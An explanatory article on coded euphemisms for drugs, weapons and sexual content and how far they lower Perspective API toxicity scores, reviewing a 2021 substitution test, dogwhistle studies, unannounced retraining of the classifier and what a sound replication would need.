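# Coded euphemisms for drugs, weapons and sexual content, and why toxicity classifiers miss them

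## What are coded euphemisms, and what does a toxicity score measure?

A coded euphemism is an ordinary-sounding word that a writer uses with a second, less obvious meaning. "Pot" can mean marijuana, "ice" can mean methamphetamine, and "heater" can mean a gun. People use such words in online posts about drugs, weapons and sex, sometimes because the plain word would break a site's rules and sometimes because that is how their group talks. These words are a problem for content moderation, which is deciding what posts stay on a site, because they are usually harmless.

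Many sites moderate with help from a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The best known is Perspective API, a free text-scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. Perspective tends to score a sentence lower when it contains a coded euphemism instead of the plain word, but the measured gap is small. Plain talk about drugs or weapons also scores low on average, because Jigsaw built the service to find rudeness rather than illegal trade.

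### Kinds of coded word

*Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) defines euphemisms as "ordinary-sounding words with a secret meaning". The target keyword is the plain name for the thing, such as "marijuana" for "pot". The paper's examples cover drugs, weapons and sex, but not all of them are euphemisms in the strict sense. "Ammo" for bullets has only one meaning, and "tits" for breasts is crude but not secret. The table below separates these words from strict euphemisms and adds two other ways of departing from the plain word.

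| Kind of wording | Example | Innocent everyday meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Coded euphemism | "pot", "ice", "heater" | Yes, and usually the commoner one |
| Open slang | "ammo" for bullets | No |
| Crude synonym | "tits" for breasts | Seldom |
| Altered spelling | The plain word with a character changed | No |
| Emoji | A small picture in place of the word | Often |

The first kind is hard to identify because the words also have everyday meanings. One sentence that Zhu and colleagues collected is about vendors of "ice" and how pure their product is. A human reader can work out from the mention of purity that "ice" means a drug. Another sentence, from Reddit, reads "I love having coke with ice", which contains two well-known drug words but is about a soft drink. Readers can often tell that a word is coded without knowing what it stands for. A moderator in that position may suspect a post but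 be unable to say whether it breaks a rule.

A vulgar word for a body part is rude in itself, so it will probably raise a toxicity score, whereas an innocent-looking word should lower it. A test that groups both kinds as "euphemisms" and reports a single average mixes two opposite effects.

A coded word is weak evidence that the writer meant to hide something. Zhu and colleagues describe fringe groups that use euphemisms to conceal what they are discussing, and users who invent a new word as soon as a site bans the old one. But they also note that online communities develop their own vernacular over time. Many of the drug posts they study come from Reddit forums with names such as "Drugs" and "DarkNetMarkets", where a person who writes "pot" isn't hiding the subject. Police can also look up drug slang in a reference list that the United States Drug Enforcement Administration compiles for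 law enforcement.

Algospeak, a newer term, means wording that someone has changed because they believe a platform's software penalises the plain word. The belief may be wrong, and the subject may be lawful. For example, a sex educator who avoids the word "sex" for fear of losing viewers is using algospeak. Algospeak can be a euphemism, an altered spelling or an emoji, so it can appear in more than one row of the table. "Pot" is usually not algospeak, since people said it long before online platforms existed.

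### Ban lists and trained classifiers

The oldest automatic defence is the ban list, a list of words that trigger removal or review wherever they appear. A ban list is easy to set up and gives users a clear rule. It works tolerably well for words with one meaning, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a word with two meanings causes errors whether or not it is listed. If a site leaves "pot" off the list, posts about marijuana get through, and if it adds the word, the software stops posts about soup, kitchen cupboards and lilies. Even lists made up only of swearwords produce embarrassing mistakes. Users can also work out what is on a list by noticing which posts disappear, and they change their vocabulary to avoid it.

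A trained classifier works from examples instead of a list. People label a large number of comments, and a learning program adjusts the model until its output comes close to their labels. The model can then score comments that nobody has labelled. When Perspective launched, Google's *When computers learn to swear* described the score as a measure of how similar a comment is to comments that people had called "toxic" or likely to make someone leave a conversation.

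A classifier scores the whole comment, so it can in principle give different scores to a comment about a pot of soup and one about a person smoking pot. Whether it does depends on the distinctions it learned from its labelled examples. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, warned that its models would miss patterns of toxicity that were new to them and would wrongly flag comments that merely resembled earlier toxic ones.

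### What Perspective looks for

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a wave of coordinated online abuse. Jigsaw concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and based its definition of toxicity on that effect. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

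The service separately scores several qualities, which Jigsaw calls attributes. The main attributes are toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit. Profanity means swearing and other obscene language, an identity attack is a hateful comment about someone because of who they are, and a threat expresses an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. These definitions come from the documentation for the *perspective package*, a tool for using the service from the R programming language.

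No attribute covers drugs or weapons. The threat attribute doesn't fit a polite offer to sell a pistol, because the offer expresses no intention to hurt anybody. Jigsaw also published eight attributes based on moderation decisions at the *New York Times*, such as "spam", "incoherent" and "likely to reject", none of which covers either subject. The people who labelled the training comments had no reason to consider drugs or weapons. According to Rieder and Skop, they rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", then marked whether it was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity.

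Sexual content, by contrast, has its own attribute, so a coded sexual remark could in principle score low for toxicity and high for sexual explicitness. But in 2021, Rieder and Skop found that this attribute was still experimental, while the rest of the main list was in production. Jigsaw had tested experimental attributes less thoroughly and discouraged their use on live sites. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and report that researchers generally keep the toxicity score and drop the others.

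Perspective spread widely despite its narrow purpose. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that the *New York Times*, Reddit and a range of news sites and forums used it to help moderators flag content for review. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) adds the Spanish newspaper *El País* and the gaming platform Faceit, and Jigsaw also names the *Wall Street Journal* and the comment service Disqus. Jigsaw reported 500 million requests a day in a 2021 press release. Academic use grew too, partly because the service was free and covered 18 languages.

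The closure ends all of this at once. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers users no direct help in moving to another system.

### What a score of 0.6 means

Every attribute score is a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's documentation, as Rieder and Skop quote it, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute. A toxicity score of 0.6 therefore estimates that a reader is more likely than not to find the comment toxic. The score doesn't measure how bad the comment is, so a mild insult that almost everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that many readers would miss.

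A classifier scores new comments that no raters have read, so it is misleading to explain the score as the share of raters who found a comment toxic, though this explanation is popular. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023), for example, write in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* that a text gets 0.6 if six out of ten raters labelled it toxic. That fairly describes how labels from several people can become a single training value. Hartmann and colleagues state that the classifier's score does not correspond to agreement among raters, severity, or how common toxic comments are.

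Their reason is a technical one. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic and half were not. Real discussions look nothing like that, and the difference matters a good deal. Suppose that 0.6 is exactly right for the balanced set, so that among comments with this score the odds of being toxic are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Now take a forum where one comment in ten is toxic. The starting odds there are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence yields

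1.5 × (1/9) ≈ 0.17,

which is a probability of about 14 per cent. By the same arithmetic a score of 0.9 would correspond to an even chance. The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless comments in the forum otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, which is generous.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took a more favourable view in *RealToxicityPrompts*, arguing that the score can meaningfully be read as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, meaning that it had adjusted the outputs to match observed frequencies. The two views can be reconciled, because calibration holds for the mixture of comments the developer used for it, and a user who scores a different mixture cannot count on it.

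*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) supports a cautious reading of toxicity scores. It compared participants' ratings of comments with Perspective's scores and found a weak correlation of 0.39. The share of comments that participants found toxic rose with the score, but it never passed one half, even among the highest-scoring comments. A comment counted as toxic only if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse, and a lower bar would have given larger shares. One compliment that opened with a swearword scored 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic.

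Toxicity scores roughly rank comments by how likely they are to offend, which is enough for many practical purposes. But a small difference in scores does not show how many readers would react differently. If one version of a sentence scores 0.05 lower than another, that does not mean five readers in a hundred would change their minds about it.

### How sites turn scores into decisions

A score has no effect until a site attaches an action to it, usually by setting a threshold above which it flags, queues or removes a text. The commenting system Talk has a default threshold of 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. A person whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version scores below 0.8, it appears as normal. Otherwise, the software holds it for a moderator to review. The forum software Discourse has two settings for its Perspective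 plug-in, with suggested values of about 0.85 for warning the writer and 0.9 for alerting moderators to a published post.

Other sites use the scores to sort comments. The *New York Times* once had enough staff to moderate comments on only about 10 per cent of its articles and kept comments closed on the rest. With Jigsaw it developed Moderator, a tool that sorts comments by score so that staff can handle similar ones together. According to Perspective API's *Case Studies*, the paper was then able to triple the number of articles with comments. Some sites also publish low-scoring comments without any human review, a use that Rieder and Skop describe. This is the riskiest use for coded language, because a moderator may never see a coded comment that receives a low score.

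Papers differ on what threshold Jigsaw recommends. Nogara and colleagues cite its documentation for a value of 0.7, while *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of toxicity on Reddit, cites the documentation for 0.75. The guidance may have changed between the two, or one of them may be mistaken. Researchers have often used lower thresholds. Gehman and colleagues counted everything above 0.5 as toxic, and Nogara and colleagues give 0.5 to 0.7 as the general range. Hartmann and colleagues object that published thresholds were validated only for particular datasets and tasks, and that many studies never report which value they used.

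Jigsaw was much clearer about what should happen above the threshold. Conversation AI advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors", and suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to review. Jigsaw's documentation later listed fully automated moderation among the "uses to avoid", along with building scores into profiles of individual users. Its makers described Perspective API as a way to lighten the work of human decision-makers without replacing them.

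Whether a coded word makes a practical difference also depends on the threshold. Suppose a post about buying marijuana scores 0.25 in plain language and 0.20 when "pot" replaces the drug's name. On a site that uses Talk's default threshold of 0.8, both versions are published immediately and no moderator is alerted. The coded word changes the outcome only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, or if moderators work through a queue sorted by score and stop between the two.

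## How much lower do euphemisms score than the plain words?

The main figures come from a short experiment near the end of the paper by Zhu and colleagues. They used Perspective to score real sentences containing a target keyword such as "marijuana", then replaced the keyword with a euphemism and scored each sentence again. Nothing else in the sentence changed, so any difference between the two scores comes from the swapped word. The average score fell by 0.031 for drugs, 0.003 for weapons and 0.090 for sexual terms.

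Most of the paper is about software for finding and interpreting euphemisms. The researchers had not yet tried the software with professional moderators, and they ran the substitution test as a "preliminary experiment" on whether moderators might find it useful. The test takes up one paragraph and one small table in a discussion of limitations, so it is weak evidence for general claims about coded language and moderation.

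### The posts and the word lists

The drug sentences come from 1,271,907 posts in 46 Reddit forums, written between February 2008 and December 2017. Almost 45 per cent of the posts are from the forum "Bitcoin", and 29 per cent are from "Drugs". Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), who reused the collection in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, remark that "Bitcoin" and some other forums are only loosely connected with drugs. This probably did little harm to the substitution test, which used only sentences that named a drug. After cleaning the data, Song and colleagues had about 4.8 million sentences, of which about 281,000, or 6 per cent, contained one of 46 explicit drug names.

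The weapons collection has 310,898 posts. It combines posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and from forums where cybercriminals trade tools and stolen data, with example sentences from Slangpedia, an online slang dictionary. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of the tested sentences came from each source. For sexuality, they used 2,894,869 Gab posts from January to October 2018.

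The researchers used existing lists to match plain words with euphemisms. They took 33 drug keywords from a reference that the Drug Enforcement Administration compiles for police. They took the nine weapon keywords and their euphemisms from the Online Slang Dictionary, Slangpedia and the Urban Thesaurus, and the 12 sexual keywords from the Online Slang Dictionary alone. They acknowledge that the drug list cannot be complete or free of errors, because drug slang changes quickly.

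They randomly sampled these collections for 1,000 sentences containing a target keyword, apparently 1,000 for each topic, though the wording is ambiguous. The sentences did not have to break any rule. One sentence in the drug collection, for example, is by someone who mentions being a recovering heroin addict. A low score for a sentence like that is not a moderation failure, but the test cannot distinguish the sentence from an offer to sell heroin.

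### The measured gap

The first two columns of figures below are the averages that Zhu and colleagues report. The other two follow from them by subtraction and division.

| Topic | Average with plain word | Average with euphemism | Drop | Drop as share of plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.209 | 0.178 | 0.031 | 15% |
| Weapons | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.003 | 1% |
| Sexuality | 0.612 | 0.522 | 0.090 | 15% |

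The drug and sexual averages fell by nearly the same proportion, although the sexual average fell about three times as far in absolute terms. The weapons average barely fell, by somewhere between 0.002 and 0.004 after allowing for rounding. Zhu and colleagues write that sentences with the plain word have "higher (or at least comparable)" scores, and conclude that euphemisms "could help" a writer escape moderation based on Perspective.

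For drugs and weapons, the low starting score matters more than the drop. With the plain name, the average sentence scores 0.209 for drugs and 0.235 for weapons. Replacing the drug's name lowers the score by 0.031. A drug or weapon sentence with an average score would therefore stay below thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in either wording.

Only a threshold close to 0.2 would fall between the two drug averages, and the thresholds in ordinary use are much higher. *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) used a main threshold of 0.8 and went down to 0.2 only to check that its findings held at other cut-offs. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) counted a comment as toxic only if it scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity.

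Even an open recommendation to buy drugs can score close to zero. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) includes a passage written by a language model that advises readers to buy marijuana seeds from a supplier with a good range and a trustworthy warranty. It names marijuana repeatedly, yet Perspective gave it 0.084. Llama Guard, a classifier with categories for harmful subjects, gave it 0.93. The passage was chosen because the two scores were so far apart, so it is an extreme case.

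Sexual terms are the only topic where the average drop could plausibly matter. The average score falls from 0.612 with the plain word to 0.522 with the euphemism, which removes four-fifths of its margin above a threshold of 0.5. A site that queues posts for review at 0.5 might therefore miss a fair number of them because of euphemisms, whereas a site with a threshold of 0.9 would flag few of these sentences with either wording.

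The topics in the table come from different sites, so the differences between their scores don't reflect topic alone. A sentence from Gab that mentions sex may also contain insults and swearing, which remain when the researchers swap one word. Many of the drug sentences come from forums where users compare products and experiences. Even with euphemisms, the sexual sentences average two and a half times the score of the plain drug sentences, and some of that difference probably comes from how people write on the two sites.

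### What the averages leave out

The paper reports six averages, with no measure of spread and no test of statistical significance. It also omits the share of sentences that scored above a threshold in plain language and below it with a euphemism, which is the number a moderator would most want. The average drop is a poor substitute for that number, as two invented sets of five sentences show.

| Sentence | Set A, plain | Set A, coded | Set B, plain | Set B, coded |
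|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| **Number above 0.5** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In both sets, the average score falls from 0.21 to 0.18, close to the real result for drugs. In set A, every sentence's score falls by 0.03, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing in either version. In set B, the same site flags two of the plain sentences but misses both when they are rewritten with euphemisms. The real drug scores could resemble either set.

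The averages do put a ceiling on how many sentences a site could have flagged in the first place. No score can be below zero, so if the average is 0.209, the share of sentences scoring at least 0.9 can be no more than

0.209 / 0.9 ≈ 0.23,

or 23 per cent. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 42 per cent for a threshold of 0.5. The real shares are probably much smaller, since the ceilings assume that every other sentence scores exactly zero.

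*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, suggests that many scores fall just below the threshold for a flag. It tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful and harmless statements in which the hate is mostly implied. Perspective missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Yet it would score a random hateful statement above a random harmless one about 83 per cent of the time, so it was often ranking the statements correctly but leaving the hateful ones below the threshold. On Civil Comments, a collection of longer and more openly abusive comments, it missed 20.9 per cent. The texts in the two collections differ in much more than a word, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of substituting a euphemism. But where scores are bunched near a threshold, a small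 change in either the score or the threshold can alter many decisions.

Some of the missing information on significance can be worked out. Suppose there were 1,000 sentences per topic, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the changes in score, a measure of how much they vary from one sentence to the next. The average change then has a standard error of *s*/√1000. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the weapons result differs from zero only if

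0.003 > 1.96 × *s*/√1000,

which requires *s* to be below about 0.05. If the individual changes vary by more than that, which seems quite possible, the result for weapons is indistinguishable from no effect at all. For drugs the limit on *s* is about 0.5, and scores that average around 0.2 are most unlikely to vary so much. The drop for drugs is therefore very probably more than chance, and the drop for sexual terms is safer still.

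That calculation overstates the amount of evidence because it treats every sentence as independent. The test used only 33 drug keywords, nine weapon keywords and 12 sexual ones, so many sentences must have shared the same swap. A thousand sentences can give a precise average for the words tested but little information about other euphemisms.

### Which words went into the sentences

Zhu and colleagues write that they replaced each keyword with "one of its identified euphemisms". Most keywords have several, and the researchers do not explain how they chose among them. It is also unclear whether "identified" refers to the reference lists or to words that their own software had matched with a keyword. The second would be a serious problem, because the software's first match was right for only 20 per cent of the drug euphemisms, and a wrong match would put the name of a different drug into the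 sentence.

The paper's two examples, "weed" and "dope", are well-known slang. A model trained on ordinary online comments has probably seen "weed" used to mean marijuana many times, and may treat it much like "marijuana". A less familiar euphemism, or one with a stronger everyday meaning such as "ice", might lower the score further. The drop of 0.031 would understate the effect of truly coded words if most of the swaps used well-known slang, but it could already be close to the maximum if most used obscure words.

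The sexual list has a different problem, because its crude synonyms may have raised scores. Besides "tits", the published examples include "hooker" and "whore" for prostitution. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* recorded a score of 0.93 for one short phrase with a swearword in the middle. If half of the sexual swaps raised the score by 0.10, the other half would have to lower it by 0.28 to produce the reported average drop of 0.090. An innocent-looking sexual euphemism could therefore lower the score by several times the published figure.

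The effect of substitution can vary widely between expressions. Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, ran the test in the opposite direction, replacing the euphemisms in 1,382 sentences with their literal meanings. They used a different classifier, which estimates the probability that a text is offensive, and this probability rose by 30 per cent on average. Replacing "go all the way" raised it by 191 per cent, while replacing "drinking problem" lowered it by 6 per cent. Even for two forms of the same expression, the increase was 157 per cent for "got clean" and only 1 per cent for "getting clean". But the collection has just one euphemistic sentence with "got clean" and two with "getting clean", so these figures may reflect the surrounding sentences as much as the words.

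The 30 per cent does not show that the effect is twice as large as Zhu and colleagues found. Measured in the same direction, Zhu's drug result is a rise of 17 per cent between two averages, from 0.178 to 0.209. Gavidia and colleagues instead averaged the percentage changes for individual sentences, which gives great weight to tiny scores. A sentence that goes from 0.02 to 0.06 counts as a rise of 200 per cent, although no site would act on either score. Gavidia's euphemisms are also mostly polite expressions about death, work, politics and people's bodies, and only 183 of the sentences concern substances or sexual activity.

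### Edited sentences and real coded posts

Zhu and colleagues compared posts that people really wrote with copies in which the researchers had replaced a plain word with a coded one. This isolates the effect of that word, but it doesn't measure the effect of writing in code, because the edited versions never had to work as messages. Someone who wants to hide a sale may also leave out the price, avoid naming a second drug or write a shorter post, and any of these choices could change the score.

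The drug test also used only sentences that contained explicit drug names, and these may differ in tone from other drug talk. Song and colleagues had two annotators mark the drug words in 1,000 sentences from the same Reddit collection, chosen at random from those that contained none of the 46 explicit names. The annotators marked 447 words. Some of these were probably explicit names missing from the list, but the count shows that people on these forums often discuss drugs without using the standard names.

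The test also doesn't measure how well deliberate evasion works. The researchers don't know whether the people in their collections meant to get past moderators, and they had no collection in which people used euphemisms only to do that. They suggest people may have other reasons. On a forum for discussing drug experiences, for example, someone who always wrote "marijuana" instead of "pot" might be suspected of being an undercover police officer.

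### Tests with coded hate terms

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger substitution test on Perspective. It concerns dogwhistles, expressions that have one meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, for a smaller group. "Cosmopolitan", for instance, means worldly to most people but is a hostile term for Jewish people among some antisemites. The researchers took 237 hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detectors. Each sentence had a gap for the name of a group, and one, for example, declared that the group is disgusting. The researchers filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs and dogwhistles, using racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms, to produce 7,665 sentences.

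Sentences with dogwhistles scored lower than those with ordinary group names or slurs on toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack, for all three kinds of prejudice. Mendelsohn and colleagues describe the coded sentences as "far less toxic" in Perspective's ratings, but they chart the averages without printing the values, so we can't compare the difference exactly with the drop of 0.031 for drugs. They do list the words they used, which makes their test easier to examine than the one by Zhu and colleagues.

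Coded words can be expected to lower scores more in hate speech than in talk about drugs or guns. Calling a group of people disgusting attacks them, and naming the group makes it an attack on their identity. If "cosmopolitans" replaces the name, the sentence can read as a complaint about well-travelled people. A sentence about buying marijuana attacks nobody in either wording, so a euphemism has little toxicity to remove. The dogwhistle result is good evidence that a coded word can lower a Perspective score considerably when the plain word was contributing to an insult, but it would be unsafe to assume an effect of the same size for drugs or guns.

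On average, the slurs scored lower for toxicity than the ordinary group names did, with the largest difference for antisemitic slurs. The exception was the N-word, which almost always scored higher than "Black" or "Black people" in the same sentence. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that Perspective didn't recognise some of the other slurs as names for groups. Crude sexual words, likewise, may raise the score only if the model has learned that they are vulgar. An unfamiliar one might lower the score, just as an innocent-looking euphemism would.

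Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test for drug, weapon or sexual words, though a small one could be buried in a longer paper. Later studies have mostly had other aims. Song and colleagues tested how well software picks out drug words in context. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) compares Perspective with OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard on sensitive posts, but does not swap words within them. The 2021 averages also come from an older version of Perspective, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that its scores have shifted since then.

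## Would the same test give the same result today?

The scores would almost certainly be different, but the gap between those for plain words and euphemisms could be wider or narrower. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since Zhu and colleagues published their averages in 2021, often without telling users. Their paper doesn't give the test date, model version or list of swaps, so nobody could repeat the test exactly, even with the same posts.

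Retraining the model doesn't make the old comparison wrong. If Zhu and colleagues scored both versions of each sentence with the same model, any quirk of that model affected both. But their figures describe only that model as it was when they tested it.

### Retraining without version numbers

Retraining a model, which means teaching it again with new or corrected examples, can change the score of a text that nobody has edited. Hartmann and colleagues accept that toxicity classifiers need updates because slurs and coded language change, but they object that Jigsaw kept no public record of what it changed. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but told users that it could not announce them all, and users had no way to request an older version.

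Perspective's toxicity classifier had version numbers early on. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), a proposal for standard fact sheets about models, compares version 1 with version 5 using a kind of substitution test, which put identity words such as "gay" and "lesbian" into toxic and harmless template sentences. Version 1 was poor at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones when they contained certain identity words. Version 5 performed more evenly across these words, so retraining had changed the test's result for particular words. By 2026 Perspective gave users no version number, so Hartmann and colleagues could only record the time of each request.

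Google was more open about a similar change in another product. In October 2021, it announced in Google Cloud's *Service announcements* that its image-analysis service was getting a new text-recognition model. It warned users that the distribution of confidence scores would change and gave them 90 days to test the new model.

### How far the scores moved

The best measurement of the change is in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, by Pozzobon and colleagues. They rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. Each sentence has an opening, called the prompt, and a continuation.

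| | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Other prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences at 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts above 0.5 fell by 46 per cent. (The paper gives 49 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.) About 10,000 prompts dropped below 0.5 and only 232 rose above it. The average fell by 0.10, roughly three times the gap of 0.031 that Zhu and colleagues measured for drugs. *Get more for less* (2024) also reports large discrepancies for examples from the collection that were rescored in September 2023.

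Some of the drops corrected obvious mistakes. The older model scored a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, at 0.87, and the newer one scored it at 0.01. A prompt explaining that arthropods are invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that many of the largest drops involved foreign names or technical terms. Most of the largest rises were for prompts with swearwords, often run together with other words, that the older model had apparently failed to recognise.

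A new model design that Jigsaw published in 2022 may explain much of the change, but Pozzobon and colleagues had scores from only two dates and couldn't say when the change happened. Some of it seems to have been recent. They rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, a few months after its publication. They took the highest score among 25 outputs for each prompt, and the average of these fell from 0.332 to 0.236. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

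The fall in RealToxicityPrompts scores probably overstates how much scores fell for ordinary text. Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, although high scores are uncommon on the web. If you choose texts that a fallible model scored highly, you collect many of its mistakes, and almost any other model will score those texts lower. Zhu and colleagues chose sentences by keyword, so their averages may have fallen less. But selection can't explain the whole fall, because UDDIA's scores also dropped, and its outputs weren't chosen for high scores.

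### Why a general fall says little about the gap

Suppose retraining lowers the average score by *a* for the plain sentences and by *b* for the coded ones. Then

new gap = old gap − (*a* − *b*).

Scores fell overall when the prompts were rescored, but the gap depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, which nobody has measured. The table starts from the real averages for drugs and adds four invented outcomes.

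| What retraining might have done | Plain word | Euphemism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the published averages) | 0.209 | 0.178 | 0.031 |
| Lowered every score by 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| Lowered every score by about a third | 0.137 | 0.117 | 0.020 |
| Also taught the model what the euphemisms mean | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Also made the model less suspicious of odd words | 0.137 | 0.090 | 0.047 |

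The last two outcomes are both plausible. A model trained on more recent comments has more chances to learn that "pot" can mean marijuana. But if the older model scored unfamiliar words too high, as it apparently did with foreign names, it may also have done so with obscure drug slang. Correcting that error would lower the coded scores and widen the gap.

There is slightly more evidence for sexual terms. "Sex" was one of the prominent words in the prompts whose scores fell below 0.5, along with "black" and "white". If scores fell more for plain sexual words than for innocent-looking euphemisms, the gap of 0.090 will have narrowed. Better recognition of crude words would narrow it further, since some of the swaps used crude synonyms. This evidence is weak, because a word can be common in those prompts without having caused their scores to fall.

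Retraining doesn't seem to have removed the effect of coded words altogether. In the dogwhistle test that Mendelsohn and colleagues published in 2023, two years after the test by Zhu and colleagues, coded sentences still scored lower. Nogara and colleagues describe another study in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially reduced the toxicity scores of German-language Telegram messages. But both results concern hate speech, not drugs, weapons or sexual content.

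### What survives the closure

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that have the same problem. Of these, 140 used Perspective to take measurements or choose which texts to keep: 61 evaluated language models, 50 studied online discussion and 29 filtered training data. Another 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers or labelled data, and 18 were critiques of it. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check the scores in any of these papers by running the texts through it again.

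Hartmann and colleagues also collected evidence of errors that remained after retraining. In one study, Perspective's F1 score for finding incivility in tweets by members of the United States Congress was no higher than 33 out of 100 at any threshold. (The F1 score combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged.) Another study found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. That difference is much larger than any average difference in the euphemism test, which also changed the wording but kept the meaning.

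A published archive preserves some of the evidence, with scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The scores were collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026, so they reflect the service in its last year. They cover six attributes, including toxicity and threat but not "sexually explicit". The archive contains record numbers instead of the texts, so a researcher has to download each original dataset and match the scores to the texts.

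None of the 77 datasets mentions drugs or weapons in its title. SimpleSafetyTests, which checks how language models handle serious risks, probably covers both subjects, but its 100 prompts are far too few. Larger general collections must contain some relevant sentences. PolygloToxicityPrompts, the source of the passage about marijuana seeds, accounts for 847,420 of the archive's records, although these are in many languages.

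Sexual language is easier to find. The archive has almost two million records from Civil Comments, and a public copy of that dataset, *civil comments*, includes the full text of each comment and a human rating of how sexually explicit it is. A researcher could take the comments rated as explicit and compare the 2026 scores of those that use plain words with the scores of those that use coded ones. The archive also has 20,000 records from a dataset on online sexism.

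None of this would be a true substitution test, because the archive has no scores for the same text with one word changed.

The archive could reveal more about how the scores of particular words have changed. It includes RealToxicityPrompts, so the same prompts should have scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Pozzobon and colleagues put their data online as Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*. A researcher could take every prompt that mentions a drug, a weapon or sex, separate plain words from euphemisms, and see which group's scores fell further. That would give a rough estimate of *a* − *b* without further access to Perspective.

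### What a sound repeat would need

Repeating the test requires a model that stays fixed throughout. Perspective could still be used until it closes, but only by people who already have access, because Jigsaw stopped taking new requests after February. They would have to score both versions of every sentence in one session and record the date, since scores from different dates can make comparisons misleading. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, kept old toxicity scores for some models while adding new ones for others. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd out of 37. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) avoids this problem by using Perspective mainly to compare parties and countries, not to measure change over time.

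After the closure, a researcher would need a model with downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The obvious candidate is Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data Jigsaw released for public competitions. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), Detoxify's scores for tweets correlated with Perspective's at 0.85. For OpenAI's moderation service, the correlation was 0.72 in the same paper and about 0.60 in *Get more for less*. Hartmann and colleagues also object that OpenAI can change the model behind its service without changing the name.

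Even 0.85 leaves plenty of room for disagreement about single words. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 0.22, as the rescored prompts did, the typical error in predicting one from the other would be

0.22 × √(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.12,

or nearly four times the drug gap. A test on Detoxify would therefore be a new result about Detoxify, and couldn't confirm or refute the one from 2021.

The researchers should use natural sentences and replace plain words with euphemisms. They should also take posts whose writers chose a coded word, have people confirm what it means, and replace it with the plain word. The test should include innocent uses of the coded words, to show whether the classifier can tell the two meanings apart. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so the swapped word must come before that point.

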